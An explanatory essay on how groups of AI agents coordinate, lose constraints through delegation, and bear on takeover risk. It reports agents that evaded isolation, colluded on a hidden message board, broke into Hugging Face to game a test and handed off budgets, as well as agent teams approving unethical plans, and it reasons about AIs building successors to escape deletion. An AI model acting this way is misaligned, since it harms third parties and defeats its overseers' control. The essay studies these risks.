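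None of these agents depended on another's work, so if one overlooked a flaw, the others could carry on as before. In Anthropic's fantasy-game test, by contrast, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to work on a shared program, and each agent's code had to fit with everyone else's. To change the program, an agent submitted a proposal, called a pull request, which had to be merged into the main version.

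As the groups grew, the agents merged a smaller share of their proposals, and the drop was steepest with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Brooks described a similar problem in human software teams, where adding people increases the work of coordinating them.

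Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals because each agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself, which left little to conflict over. Only Sonnet 5 both merged a high share of its proposals and worked to a fair extent on files that other agents had also written. A high merge rate can therefore come from cooperating well or from avoiding cooperation. Avoiding it is often sensible, and human engineers also divide programs into parts so that they don't have to consult one another all day. But despite the better cooperation, even Sonnet 5's games didn't run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were impossible to understand.

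The software company Cursor had a similar problem with an early swarm and made more progress with it. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the company's July 2026 account, Lin says the swarm built a web browser that proved the concept but fell far short of polished software. The agents made about 1,000 changes an hour. One agent was assigned to resolve conflicts among them, but it held up more work than it released.

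Cursor then asked its old and new swarms to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual alone. The old swarm got stuck in conflicting changes. Every version of the new swarm passed all of a test suite that had millions of queries and that the agents didn't know existed, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

Cursor had to reorganise the work so that the new swarm could make 1,000 changes a second. Planning agents split the goal into ever smaller tasks and wrote no code, while worker agents wrote code and made no plans, so each agent had less to keep track of. Planners sometimes had the same thing built twice in different ways without knowing it. Cursor therefore had them record their decisions in shared documents and linked the code to those documents so that an automatic check could catch mismatches.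 A neutral agent settled conflicts between changes. The agents also kept a short guide to surprising discoveries, which every new agent received at the start.

These are mostly remedies a human organisation would use, adapted to a much faster pace. They suggest that much of the old swarm's trouble came from its organisation, and that a better one can raise the useful size of a group considerably. But the comparison comes from a company that sells the product, and because it changed many things at once, it doesn't show which of them mattered. SQLite also comes with an unusually complete description of how it should behave, which the fantasy game lacked.

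### Learning to work with others

Imas and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which early AI teams did badly. Cemri, Pan and colleagues found that systems of several language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because the agents worked at cross-purposes, lost information when handing over work, or didn't check results properly. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. In groups without coordination, early errors grew by a factor of up to 17.2. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and the later swarms did many things that those models could not.

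According to Brown, the results were poor because developers had trained reasoning models to think alone. Messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed to prefer working by themselves. Solo training rewards a model for answers it reaches through its own reasoning, but not for sending a message that saves another agent an hour or for noticing that another agent has already finished part of the job.

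Rewarding a team of such models for its joint result does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose two agents earn a team score of 20 by working separately. If only one starts writing messages and reading the other's, it spends effort that would have earned 2 points and gets nothing useful back, so the score falls to 18. If both do it, they avoid enough duplicated work to raise the score to 26. When training makes small changes to one agent's behaviour at a time, each attempt at communication lowers the score. OpenAI's researchers have run into this problem in practice. Imas and colleagues, citing Brown, report that agents trained together easily settle into working independently.

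The agents are stuck because neither can improve the result alone, not because either is free riding. Arrow's managers, with their steel and glass, were stuck for the same reason. To improve the result, both agents must change together, or at least one must keep sending useful messages until the other learns to read them.

OpenAI now trains some of its models in environments with other agents. Understanding AI reports that the models have tools for sending messages and that the training encourages them to reach objectives together. The effect became public in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They formed teams, divided up the work and called themselves a "collective", all without being told to. Brown calls multi-agent behaviour very difficult to train. He attributes the recent success mainly to the models becoming more general and more powerful.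 He has not said what else changed, so it is hard to know how much the joint training contributed.

This bears on whether people will have to design the organisation or AI systems can work it out themselves. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that developers often coordinate agents by writing fixed roles into the software. It predicts that groups of agents will become more common because longer tasks will make the benefits of working in parallel too large to ignore. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers and has published research on management, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected groups of agents to need careful construction, much like a company. He now thinks he was wrong, and that organising work is one more thing AI can learn to do.

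Cursor's experience is a reason not to go quite that far, since its engineers redesigned the swarm by hand and that seems to have mattered. Both views could be right at different times, because a fixed role helps an agent until it can tell what the other agents need, and after that the role may get in the way.

If joint training works as its supporters expect, λ should rise from one generation of models to the next. To test this, Imas and colleagues propose that developers run growing numbers of identical copies, with the same computing power for each copy, and record how the group's output changes. Developers would publish the result alongside the usual scores for single models, which can improve enormously even if the models get no better at working together.

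## What is lost when a system delegates to parts it creates

Cursor's second swarm separated planners from workers so that each agent had less to track. But a worker in such a system may have no information about the purpose of its task beyond what the planner wrote down.

Human groups have trouble with the managers they appoint, who know more about their own work than the group does and have different interests. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. An AI agent faces a version of it when it creates other agents to do part of its work. It has to specify what each should achieve, check what it can of the results, and trust the rest.

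### Delegation without selfishness

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests, as Sotala did, that developers might build AI agents with no wish to shirk. But it also compares specifying an AI's goal to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. An agent that works hard on incomplete instructions can still do the wrong thing.

Suppose a shop asks an AI system to win back lapsed customers by email, without writing to anyone who has opted out of marketing.

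| Part | Instruction it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Win back lapsed customers by email, but contact nobody who has opted out | Asks one agent for a list of 10,000 promising customers and another to write to everyone on it |
| List agent | Find the 10,000 lapsed customers most likely to return | Asks a worker to search the database |
| Database worker | Rank everyone who has bought nothing for a year by past spending | Returns the top 10,000, of whom 400 have opted out |

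The mailing agent then writes to all 10,000. Every part below the coordinator did as instructed, and none had anything to gain from the mistake. The coordinator left out the constraint at the first handover because it didn't seem to apply to finding promising customers. Even careful agents will lose some constraints this way. If a task has ten constraints and each handover preserves each of them 95% of the time, all ten survive two handovers only 36% of the time.

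The coordinator could pass its full instructions to every part, though each part would then have more to read. That wouldn't help with constraints that nobody wrote down. Hadfield and Koh observe that people fill gaps in their contracts with shared norms, and copies of one model should be good at this because they have the same training. But the database worker can apply a norm about marketing only if it knows that the list is for marketing.

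When parts lack the same piece of information, they can also make different assumptions about it. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that assumes a financial year ending in December and another that assumes March. The agent that combines their figures receives two numbers that don't fit together, without the assumptions behind them.

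### Teams that behave worse than single agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ethical constraints survive delegation. They compared single agents with teams whose members ran on the same model and worked towards the same goal. Their main results are for Claude Opus 4.1.

In the first setting, an AI consultancy answered each of ten business requests 15 times. The researchers modelled the requests on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. Agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion.

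One request came from a bank that wanted higher profits from lending. Its most profitable customers included lower-income households and minority communities, who often extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed a fairer strategy, which scored 2 out of 7 for business value and 7 for ethics. A team of agents proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. Its plan scored 5.5 for business value and 2.5 for ethics.

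In the second setting, a software team carried out two tasks 50 times each. A project manager divided the work among programmers, who approved one another's code. One task was to write a program that recommended 50 news articles, using data in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

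The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Language models graded the consultancy proposals, judging ethics by principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The software scores came from running the programs and measuring views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
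|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
| News articles | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

Single agents refused more requests than teams did, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics. But when the researchers excluded refusals, 78% of the ethical gap in the consultancy remained. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also scored single agents higher for ethics, with an average of 72 out of 100 compared with 38 for teams. The raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

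The gain in effectiveness is less impressive than it looks, because the higher business scores partly measure the same behaviour as the lower ethics scores. The business grader marked down any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, and in the news data, false articles earned views.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong and identified two mechanisms. The first is decomposition. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did their work without considering ethics. Single agents saw the whole problem and always reasoned about the ethics.

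The second mechanism is delegation, in which agents leave it to others to object or to act on an objection. Some consultancy agents objected by email, but colleagues busy with their own tasks ignored them and then stopped writing to them. Others added warnings to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised false articles and asked the agent responsible for the ranking to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is somebody else's job.

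In another run, a constraint weakened and then disappeared. The original requirements allowed at most 5% of the recommended articles to be false, but one agent wrote documentation that set the limit at 20%. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top, and 88% of the recommendations were false. When a single agent wrote the whole program, 20% were false, which also broke the original limit. A comment in the team's code gives articles with higher misinformation scores "higher priority", which would make sense in a queue for fact-checkers, so the agent that wrote the ranking code may simply have misunderstood what the ranking was for.

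The scores are good evidence that a team can behave worse than one agent running on the same model. The evidence for the two mechanisms is weaker, because it comes from reading transcripts. A direct test would be to write the ethical constraint into every subtask and see whether the gap closes.

The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but remained just as large in the news task. The gap was large with Claude Sonnet 4, but there was no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose single agents also scored poorly on ethics. No human teams attempted the tasks, although the penalties behind the ten requests show that human firms fail in similar ways.

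### Separate roles, limited information and vetoes

Human institutions don't rely on everybody being trustworthy. They have auditors and anonymous reviewers, and they keep some information from the people who do the checking. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a system that writes documents. A Composer agent drafts the text, a Corroborator compares it with the sources, and a Critic judges whether it is clear and complete without seeing the sources. The Critic has no tool for retrieving the sources, whereas a human reviewer who was told not to look at them could do so anyway.

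This need not conflict with the finding that narrow views cause ethical failures, because the two systems withhold different things. The Critic sees the assignment and the whole draft but not the sources, while a consultancy agent working on financial projections may not see the objections that a colleague has raised. Limiting what a reviewer sees can make its judgement more independent, as long as it is still told what the work is for.

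Waites reports on 474 writing projects, 69% of which were completed. The Corroborator flagged 52% of 733 documents as containing unsupported claims. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, quality rose by an average of 25 points out of 100, or 79% relative to the first draft.

These figures don't show that the structure works. The Critic awarded the quality scores, and the Composer revised its drafts in response to the Critic's comments, so one would expect the scores to rise. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of real quality control, but a Corroborator that tossed a coin would produce about the same split. Waites didn't compare the system with a single agent or with a version whose Critic could see the sources. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. Waites acknowledges most of these limits and calls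 for controlled experiments.

In one case, the system had to summarise research from search results that contained little more than titles and authors. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. A later draft that merely listed the papers scored 28. The Composer then refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, and this response scored 85. Waites says that nobody had instructed it to do this, but the Composer's standing instructions forbid fabrication. The rejections may have led it to follow a rule it already had, which would still be useful because the first draft had broken that rule.

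Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give their critics more power. In their system for financial analysis, a planner writes down the criteria for success before the work begins, and critics can veto any result that fails them. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents whose work they check, so they are less likely to share blind spots. Setting such a criterion in advance might have saved the news program. A critic that ran the program on labelled articles and counted the false ones would have found the problem at once.

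In 522 sessions with real customers, critics objected to something in 392, and users rejected the final result in 41. The researchers therefore report a success rate of 92.1%, but that rate counts every error the user missed as a success. In the sessions where critics objected, retries added about 63% to the cost of the first attempts.

The only comparison with a single agent used one bookkeeping task with a $40 discrepancy. The team found the discrepancy in 18 of 20 trials and the single agent found it in 6 of 10. If the two were equally reliable, the team would still come out at least this far ahead by chance about 8% of the time with so few trials. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five correct answers, it abandoned three of them, which is some evidence that a separate critic is better than self-checking. However, all the researchers work for the company that built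 the system.

They also couldn't measure how often critics rejected good work, which affects whether a critic is worth having. Suppose a critic corrects 30% of wrong answers but spoils 5% of right ones. If the original answers are right 60% of the time, the critic raises accuracy to 69%. If they are right 90% of the time, it lowers accuracy to 88.5%. A useful critic can therefore start to reduce accuracy as the working agents improve.

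### Copies and successors that learn

A system also delegates when it leaves work to copies that are too far away to consult, or to a more capable successor. Copies with identical weights start with the same tendencies, but learning can change their goals as well as their abilities.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where each chest required a key. They rewarded it only for opening chests, but there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training.

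Two distant copies could develop different goals in this way even if the same formula rewarded both. A copy trained in a place where keys were scarce might come to value keys, while one trained where they were plentiful would have no reason to. Shulman's remedy of starting again from a saved copy would remove the difference, but it would also remove everything the copies had learned. To keep their skills while undoing the changes in their goals, the system would have to tell which changes in a copy's weights affected its abilities and which affected its goals.

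Salib argues that an AI would face the same difficulty in improving itself. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips trains a better one with the same reward formula. If the formula rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the first AI has created a competitor. If one shared formula covers both, their goals can still differ. The first may have learned to value bending metal, while the second discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value that instead. The first AI can copy the formula, but its learned goals are spread across billions of weights that nobody can read.

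### Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself

An AI that understood this danger might decide not to build a successor. Salib expects AI systems to recognise the risk before they are able to improve themselves, and to gain that ability before they can reliably pass on their goals. He reasons that an AI can understand the risk without being able to do advanced research, but needs both abilities to build a better AI. Building one that also shares its maker's goals is harder still. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at about human ability, at least if the decision were left to AIs.

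Progress hasn't levelled off since 2024, but this barely tests the prediction, because people still decide which systems to build. They can also use an AI to help train its successor whether or not that serves the AI's goals.

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes a similar argument and concludes that an AI shouldn't improve itself unless it can guarantee that the new version will share its goals. That standard is too strict. Suppose a successor would achieve ten times as much as the present AI if it shared the AI's goals, and nothing of value to the AI otherwise. The successor is worth building if the chance that it shares those goals is above 10%. If people were also 80% likely to delete the present AI, and the successor would escape deletion, a chance above 2% would be enough. An AI with a modest goal, such as keeping one room clean, has much less to gain. If a successor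 would do the job only 5% better, the AI would need to be more than 95% sure that the successor shared its goal.

An AI can also become more capable without retraining, by running on faster chips, using better tools or starting more copies of itself. Salib accepts that faster hardware is less risky, though he notes that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities. He is more doubtful about copies, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so each copy might want to be the one that succeeds.

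Other writers expect AIs to find the problem easier than people do. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* predicts that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, and suggests that an AI might design a successor whose workings it could understand. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an AI might find another AI's mind easier to interpret because both "think" in the same language. It adds that each generation would only have to pass on its goals to a slightly more capable one.

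An AI that thinks the same way as its successor may not find the successor's weights much easier to read. Neuroscientists have the same kind of brain as the people they study, and they still find brains hard to read. An AI can at least save an exact copy of itself, test a successor in thousands of situations and discard the successor if it fails. But a successor with different goals might notice the tests and behave as its maker hoped until they were over.

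Small steps between versions make each test easier, but their errors can add up. If each generation has a 99% chance of preserving its maker's goals, the chance that all of the first 50 do so is about 61%. Comparing each new version with the saved original as well as its predecessor would help catch gradual drift, although the original would be the least capable judge of the later versions.

Even if 99 out of 100 AIs were cautious enough to refuse to build a successor, the remaining one could still build it. Salib thinks AIs could avoid a race to build successors by making agreements based on reading one another's code. But if they are neural networks, they would need to verify what another network will do, and an AI that could do this reliably would have much less reason to fear its own successor.

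## What fragmentation means for catastrophic risk

An AI that can't trust its copies or successors will find any large plan harder to carry out, including a plan to take power from people, so fragmentation could be a safeguard. But systems without harmful aims can also cause disasters, sometimes because their parts fail to work together.

| | The parts act together | The parts don't act together |
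|---|---|---|
| The system has harmful aims | Deliberate takeover | Separate attacks and fights between factions |
| The system has no harmful aims | Obedience to a harmful principal, or one mistake repeated everywhere | Accidents that nobody intends |

In a deliberate takeover, thousands of parts could prepare while behaving normally, and act only once people could no longer stop them. They wouldn't have to be hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that a system might seek resources or freedom from interference because they help with some other task.

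People have a better chance of avoiding catastrophe if the parts have harmful aims but don't act together. The first part to attack reveals the danger, and developers can then examine or shut down the others. However, factions of AIs might fight over data centres and power stations, and people could suffer as civilians do when armies fight over their land.

A united system that has no harmful aims of its own is still dangerous if it obeys someone who does. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An AI force that obeyed every order in unison would remove that check. Unity can also spread an honest mistake, for example if every hospital in a country relies on models that make the same error about a drug.

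AI systems can cause accidents without having harmful aims or acting as a single agent. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which competing AI services make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty.

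In a simpler version, a city has 1,000 free tables and 600 groups of diners, and each group's agent tries to hold three tables so that the group can choose later. The first 333 agents take 999 tables and the next takes the last one. Although every agent has served its own group as well as it could, the other 266 groups get nothing and 666 tables stay empty that evening.

If future AI failures look like industrial accidents, as Hägele and colleagues expect, they are less likely than a takeover to be permanent, because nothing in an accident is working to defeat the people who try to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented disaster leads to extinction only if intervention, adaptation and survival all fail. But people could lose control permanently without any disaster, by handing over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back.

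### How many parts a plan needs

Suppose a harmful plan needs every part of a system to go along with it, and each part has a 99% chance of doing so. If the parts decide independently, the chance that all *n* of them go along is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 parts and 0.004% for 1,000. A large system would therefore almost never carry out the plan. If all the parts always make the same decision, the chance stays at 99% no matter how many there are.

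Copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently. If 1,000 parts run on ten different models and copies of the same model always agree, the system makes only ten independent decisions. If each model has a 99% chance of going along, the chance that all the parts go along is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and adding more copies doesn't reduce it. The protection depends on the number of different models, which may be very small even in a data centre full of copies.

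The protection also depends heavily on the plan needing every part to cooperate. The table shows the chance that enough of the 1,000 parts cooperate if each is still 99% likely to.

| Parts needed | If the parts decide independently | If the parts all decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |
| At least 990 | 58% | 99% |
| At least 980 | More than 99% | 99% |

A plan that needs only 980 of an AI's 1,000 parts is almost certain to get enough support. Few human conspiracies, armies or companies need every member to take part, and an AI's plan probably wouldn't either.

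Secrecy is different, because one informer can be enough to expose a plan. If each of 1,000 parts learns of the plan and has an independent 1% chance of telling people, the chance that none does is again 0.004%. This is a much better reason to hope that fragmentation protects people, but it holds only if the parts differ enough for some to object, those parts have a way to report what they know, and people act on the report.

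Fragmentation raises the risk of harms that a single part can cause. Suppose each of 1,000 parts has a 0.1% chance of making a disastrous mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one part makes it is about 63%. If the parts always behave alike, the chance is 0.1%, but all 1,000 would make the mistake together. Developers who vary the parts to protect against conspiracy may therefore get more accidents.

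### Conquerors who fought one another

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to overpower them. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. These copies could do research, make money and recruit human allies.

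One objection is that AIs held by many different companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replied that this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs as a whole had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them. The total numbers and resources on each side would then matter more than who had built each AI.

Karnofsky's reply assumes that the AIs would cooperate, but with so many copies, only a small share would have to. If 1% of 300 million copies joined a plan, that would be 3 million, more than the active and reserve members of the US armed forces combined. The result would then depend on whether the other 297 million defended people, stayed out of the conflict, or failed to notice it.

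Colonial history suggests that conquerors don't have to be united. In 1520, during his campaign against the Aztec Empire, Hernán Cortés had to fight a Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He defeated it, recruited many of its survivors, and took the Aztec capital the following year. In Peru, the conquistadors fought a civil war within a few years of seizing the Inca emperor, and in 1541 one faction murdered Francisco Pizarro, who had led the conquest, but Spain still kept Peru. Britain and France fought each other in India while the British East India Company was building its empire there.

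Divisions among the conquered often mattered more. In remarks reproduced on CEOInterviews' page *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, Patel says he worries most that AIs will play people off against one another, as the East India Company did with India's provinces. Cortés likewise had tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs. Countries or companies racing one another might give an AI similar openings.

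But the analogy is limited, because each rival force was itself well organised. The history is evidence that separate factions can conquer, but not that a faction can do so when its own members pursue conflicting aims. European diseases also killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, however well or badly the Spanish coordinated.

Rivalry among the conquerors sometimes saved their targets. Ethiopia bought rifles from competing European powers and used them to defeat Italy in 1896. People might similarly get help from one group of AIs against another. People also have advantages the Aztecs lacked, since they choose how to train AIs, can test them before using them, and own the computers and power stations that keep them running. These advantages are greatest early on and would shrink as people let AIs do more of the training, testing and running of these systems.

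The conquests are therefore good evidence that a takeover does not need unanimity, but much weaker evidence that AIs would want to take over or would succeed if they tried.

### Keeping the parts bounded

Even if disunity doesn't protect people automatically, developers might design for it. Eric Drexler proposed the best-known version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a particular task with limited time and resources. One might design a drug, another look for side effects and a third plan a trial, while people decide which plans to carry out. Together the services could do everything expected of a superintelligence, but none would have to pursue a long-term goal of its own.

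Drexler also thought people could prevent such systems from colluding by making them different. Systems with different training, knowledge and tasks have fewer chances to recognise a common interest, and a developer can reward one for finding faults in another's work. In the earlier calculation, this would bring their decisions closer to independence.

The main difficulty is that somebody has to connect the services. A company that can buy research, planning and purchasing services will want a coordinator to run all three, and that coordinator could end up with the long-term goals that Drexler wanted to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues, who start from Drexler's picture, warn that a better coordinating program could suddenly turn a network of limited agents into a generally intelligent system, possibly without anybody noticing. Even without a coordinator, agents might find and use one another's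 skills.

No single test would reveal the change, because each agent would look as limited as before. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. Responsibility for harm would also be hard to assign, since each agent and owner might have contributed only a little.

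They propose that agents trade in controlled markets, where the rules reward safe behaviour and agents build reputations and leave auditable records. Market design is the first of four layers of protection. The others are safety training for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. No layer has to be perfect, but together they provide strong protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

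One of the market rules is insulation, which means the agents would have no direct access to the open internet, banks or critical infrastructure. They would get outside information through approved channels, and a person would check their transactions and other outputs before these affected the real world. Checking everything would be slow, so a company that wanted its agents to keep working fast would be tempted to check less.

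Insulation protects people only if it holds against agents that look for ways around it, and a market alone can't guarantee that. In July 2026 a large group of agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them.

### The intrusion on Hugging Face

Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well the models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A later statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), attributed most of the activity to the unreleased model and called the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

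OpenAI also allowed three outside researchers to spend six days examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

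The attackers reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reports more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and that the incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

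The agents were trying to cheat on the test, not to take power. OpenAI first said that they were after the answers, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the four combinations, because a narrow aim led to a real attack and agents that began separately came to act together. It also shows that a system's fragmentation can change within days.

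The agents came to share an aim because many of them had the same problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each agent had its own task to pass, and a general method of cheating would have helped them all.

Such a method is a public good, so Olson's theory predicts that agents interested only in their own tasks would wait for others to find it. But some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in partly because they expected the research to be widely useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

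The software engineer Sean Goedecke is less impressed. In *Help peer*, he quotes an agent that noticed that helping another wouldn't benefit its own task but thought the group might find a method it could use later. He considers this ordinary bargaining and thinks it suggests that AIs will fall into the same traps as people. Many of the agents that took risks also had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their computing budgets. Still, an agent with nothing more to gain for itself has no selfish reason to help either. The evidence fits a mixture of motives, which human volunteers usually have too.

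The agents coordinated well enough to do damage, but far from perfectly. They developed rules for managing shared resources, but they also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict. One agent acted as a leader and sent out about a tenth of assignments while it was active. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* classes the group as having many leaders, one provider and arguably one principal, since every agent was working on the same test. Agents from different companies with different principals would have had less in common.

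Drexler's limits on time and resources partly worked. By the morning of 12 July, many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main attack coordinators that the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, partly for this reason and partly because the agents weren't finding what they wanted. But the limits applied to each agent, not to the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that as the budget of the agent that created the message board ran down, it passed its work to a newcomer with a larger one.

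The incident also shows how little protection a few dissenters can give. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the attack continued because it didn't need every agent. The agents' decisions were also far from independent, since they joined after reading what others had written.

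The agents had pooled what they knew more effectively than OpenAI had. According to the company, one of its teams noticed in May that an agent was using an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the importance of the agents' messages. An informer among the agents might have made no difference unless somebody had connected its report with the earlier warnings.

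### The models' values and their number

One could blame all this on the models' values rather than the number of agents. A group of agents that cared about staying within their instructions could have used the same message board to agree to stop. OpenAI takes a similar position in its technical report, saying that communication between agents isn't inherently a problem, though it can create risk. The company found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating and breaking out of bounds, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

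OpenAI has some experimental evidence for this view. In preliminary tests after the incident, running the models with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce their tendency to break into systems during the same kind of evaluation by a factor of more than 100. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, there would have been about 7 instead of 700. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less, but a single agent is enough to cause some kinds of harm.

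The group mattered as well as the agents' values. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Being in a group also seems to have affected what the agents were willing to do. Agents that recognised the attack as unethical joined it anyway, and OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the reasons models abandoned their assigned goals.

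Anderson concludes more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety of individual agents often doesn't carry over to groups. Shen and colleagues likewise found teams that behaved less ethically than single agents running on the same model. However, the agents that found the message board were mostly already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% that joined weren't a fair sample of all the agents. A better test would give agents the same impossible tasks with no way to reach one another and count how many still attacked an outside company.

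Even agents with narrow, short-term aims could make a later takeover easier. Redwood Research argues that they might leave a lasting foothold in a company's systems or spread ideas that influence later models. Part of this has a precedent, since the unreleased model had been in training while an earlier message board was running, and its agents then found a new way to communicate in July. So copies that never run at the same time can still affect one another through training.

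### Teaching AIs to cooperate, or preventing it

Trivedi and colleagues think developers train AI systems in the wrong kind of environment. The training data and tests are usually fixed, so they don't respond to what a model does. Once people use the model, competitors, customers and regulators adapt to its behaviour, and a strategy that worked on past data may stop working. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the sooner others change it. In the restaurant example, holding three tables works well for one agent but stops working when every agent does it.

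They conclude that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to be cooperative, even if it follows its instructions perfectly. They want developers to test AIs alongside other agents that adapt, to design the institutions in which AIs will operate, and to keep people able to influence the outcome. Their diagnosis explains accidents well, but their conclusion about superintelligence is less certain, because a model trained on millions of accounts of human negotiations may be good at anticipating how others react, even if nobody reacted to it during training.

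The July incident is a warning about training agents together as a remedy for fragmentation. OpenAI believes that its models learned to improvise channels from being trained to work together through an official one. The agents learned to cooperate with one another, but not with the company running the test. Trivedi and colleagues would not count this as success, because they use "cooperation" to mean how a whole society, including its people, arrives at good arrangements. Training agents together teaches this broader kind of cooperation only if it also rewards them for respecting people's interests.

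Developers could instead build AIs that can't cooperate with one another at all. Dai warned that such AIs would lose out to AIs that can. If two industries started at the same size, and the one whose agents can make deals grew 10% a year while the other didn't grow, the first would be nearly seven times as large after 20 years. A safety measure that makes AIs less useful is therefore hard to maintain unless all the main developers adopt it or governments require it.

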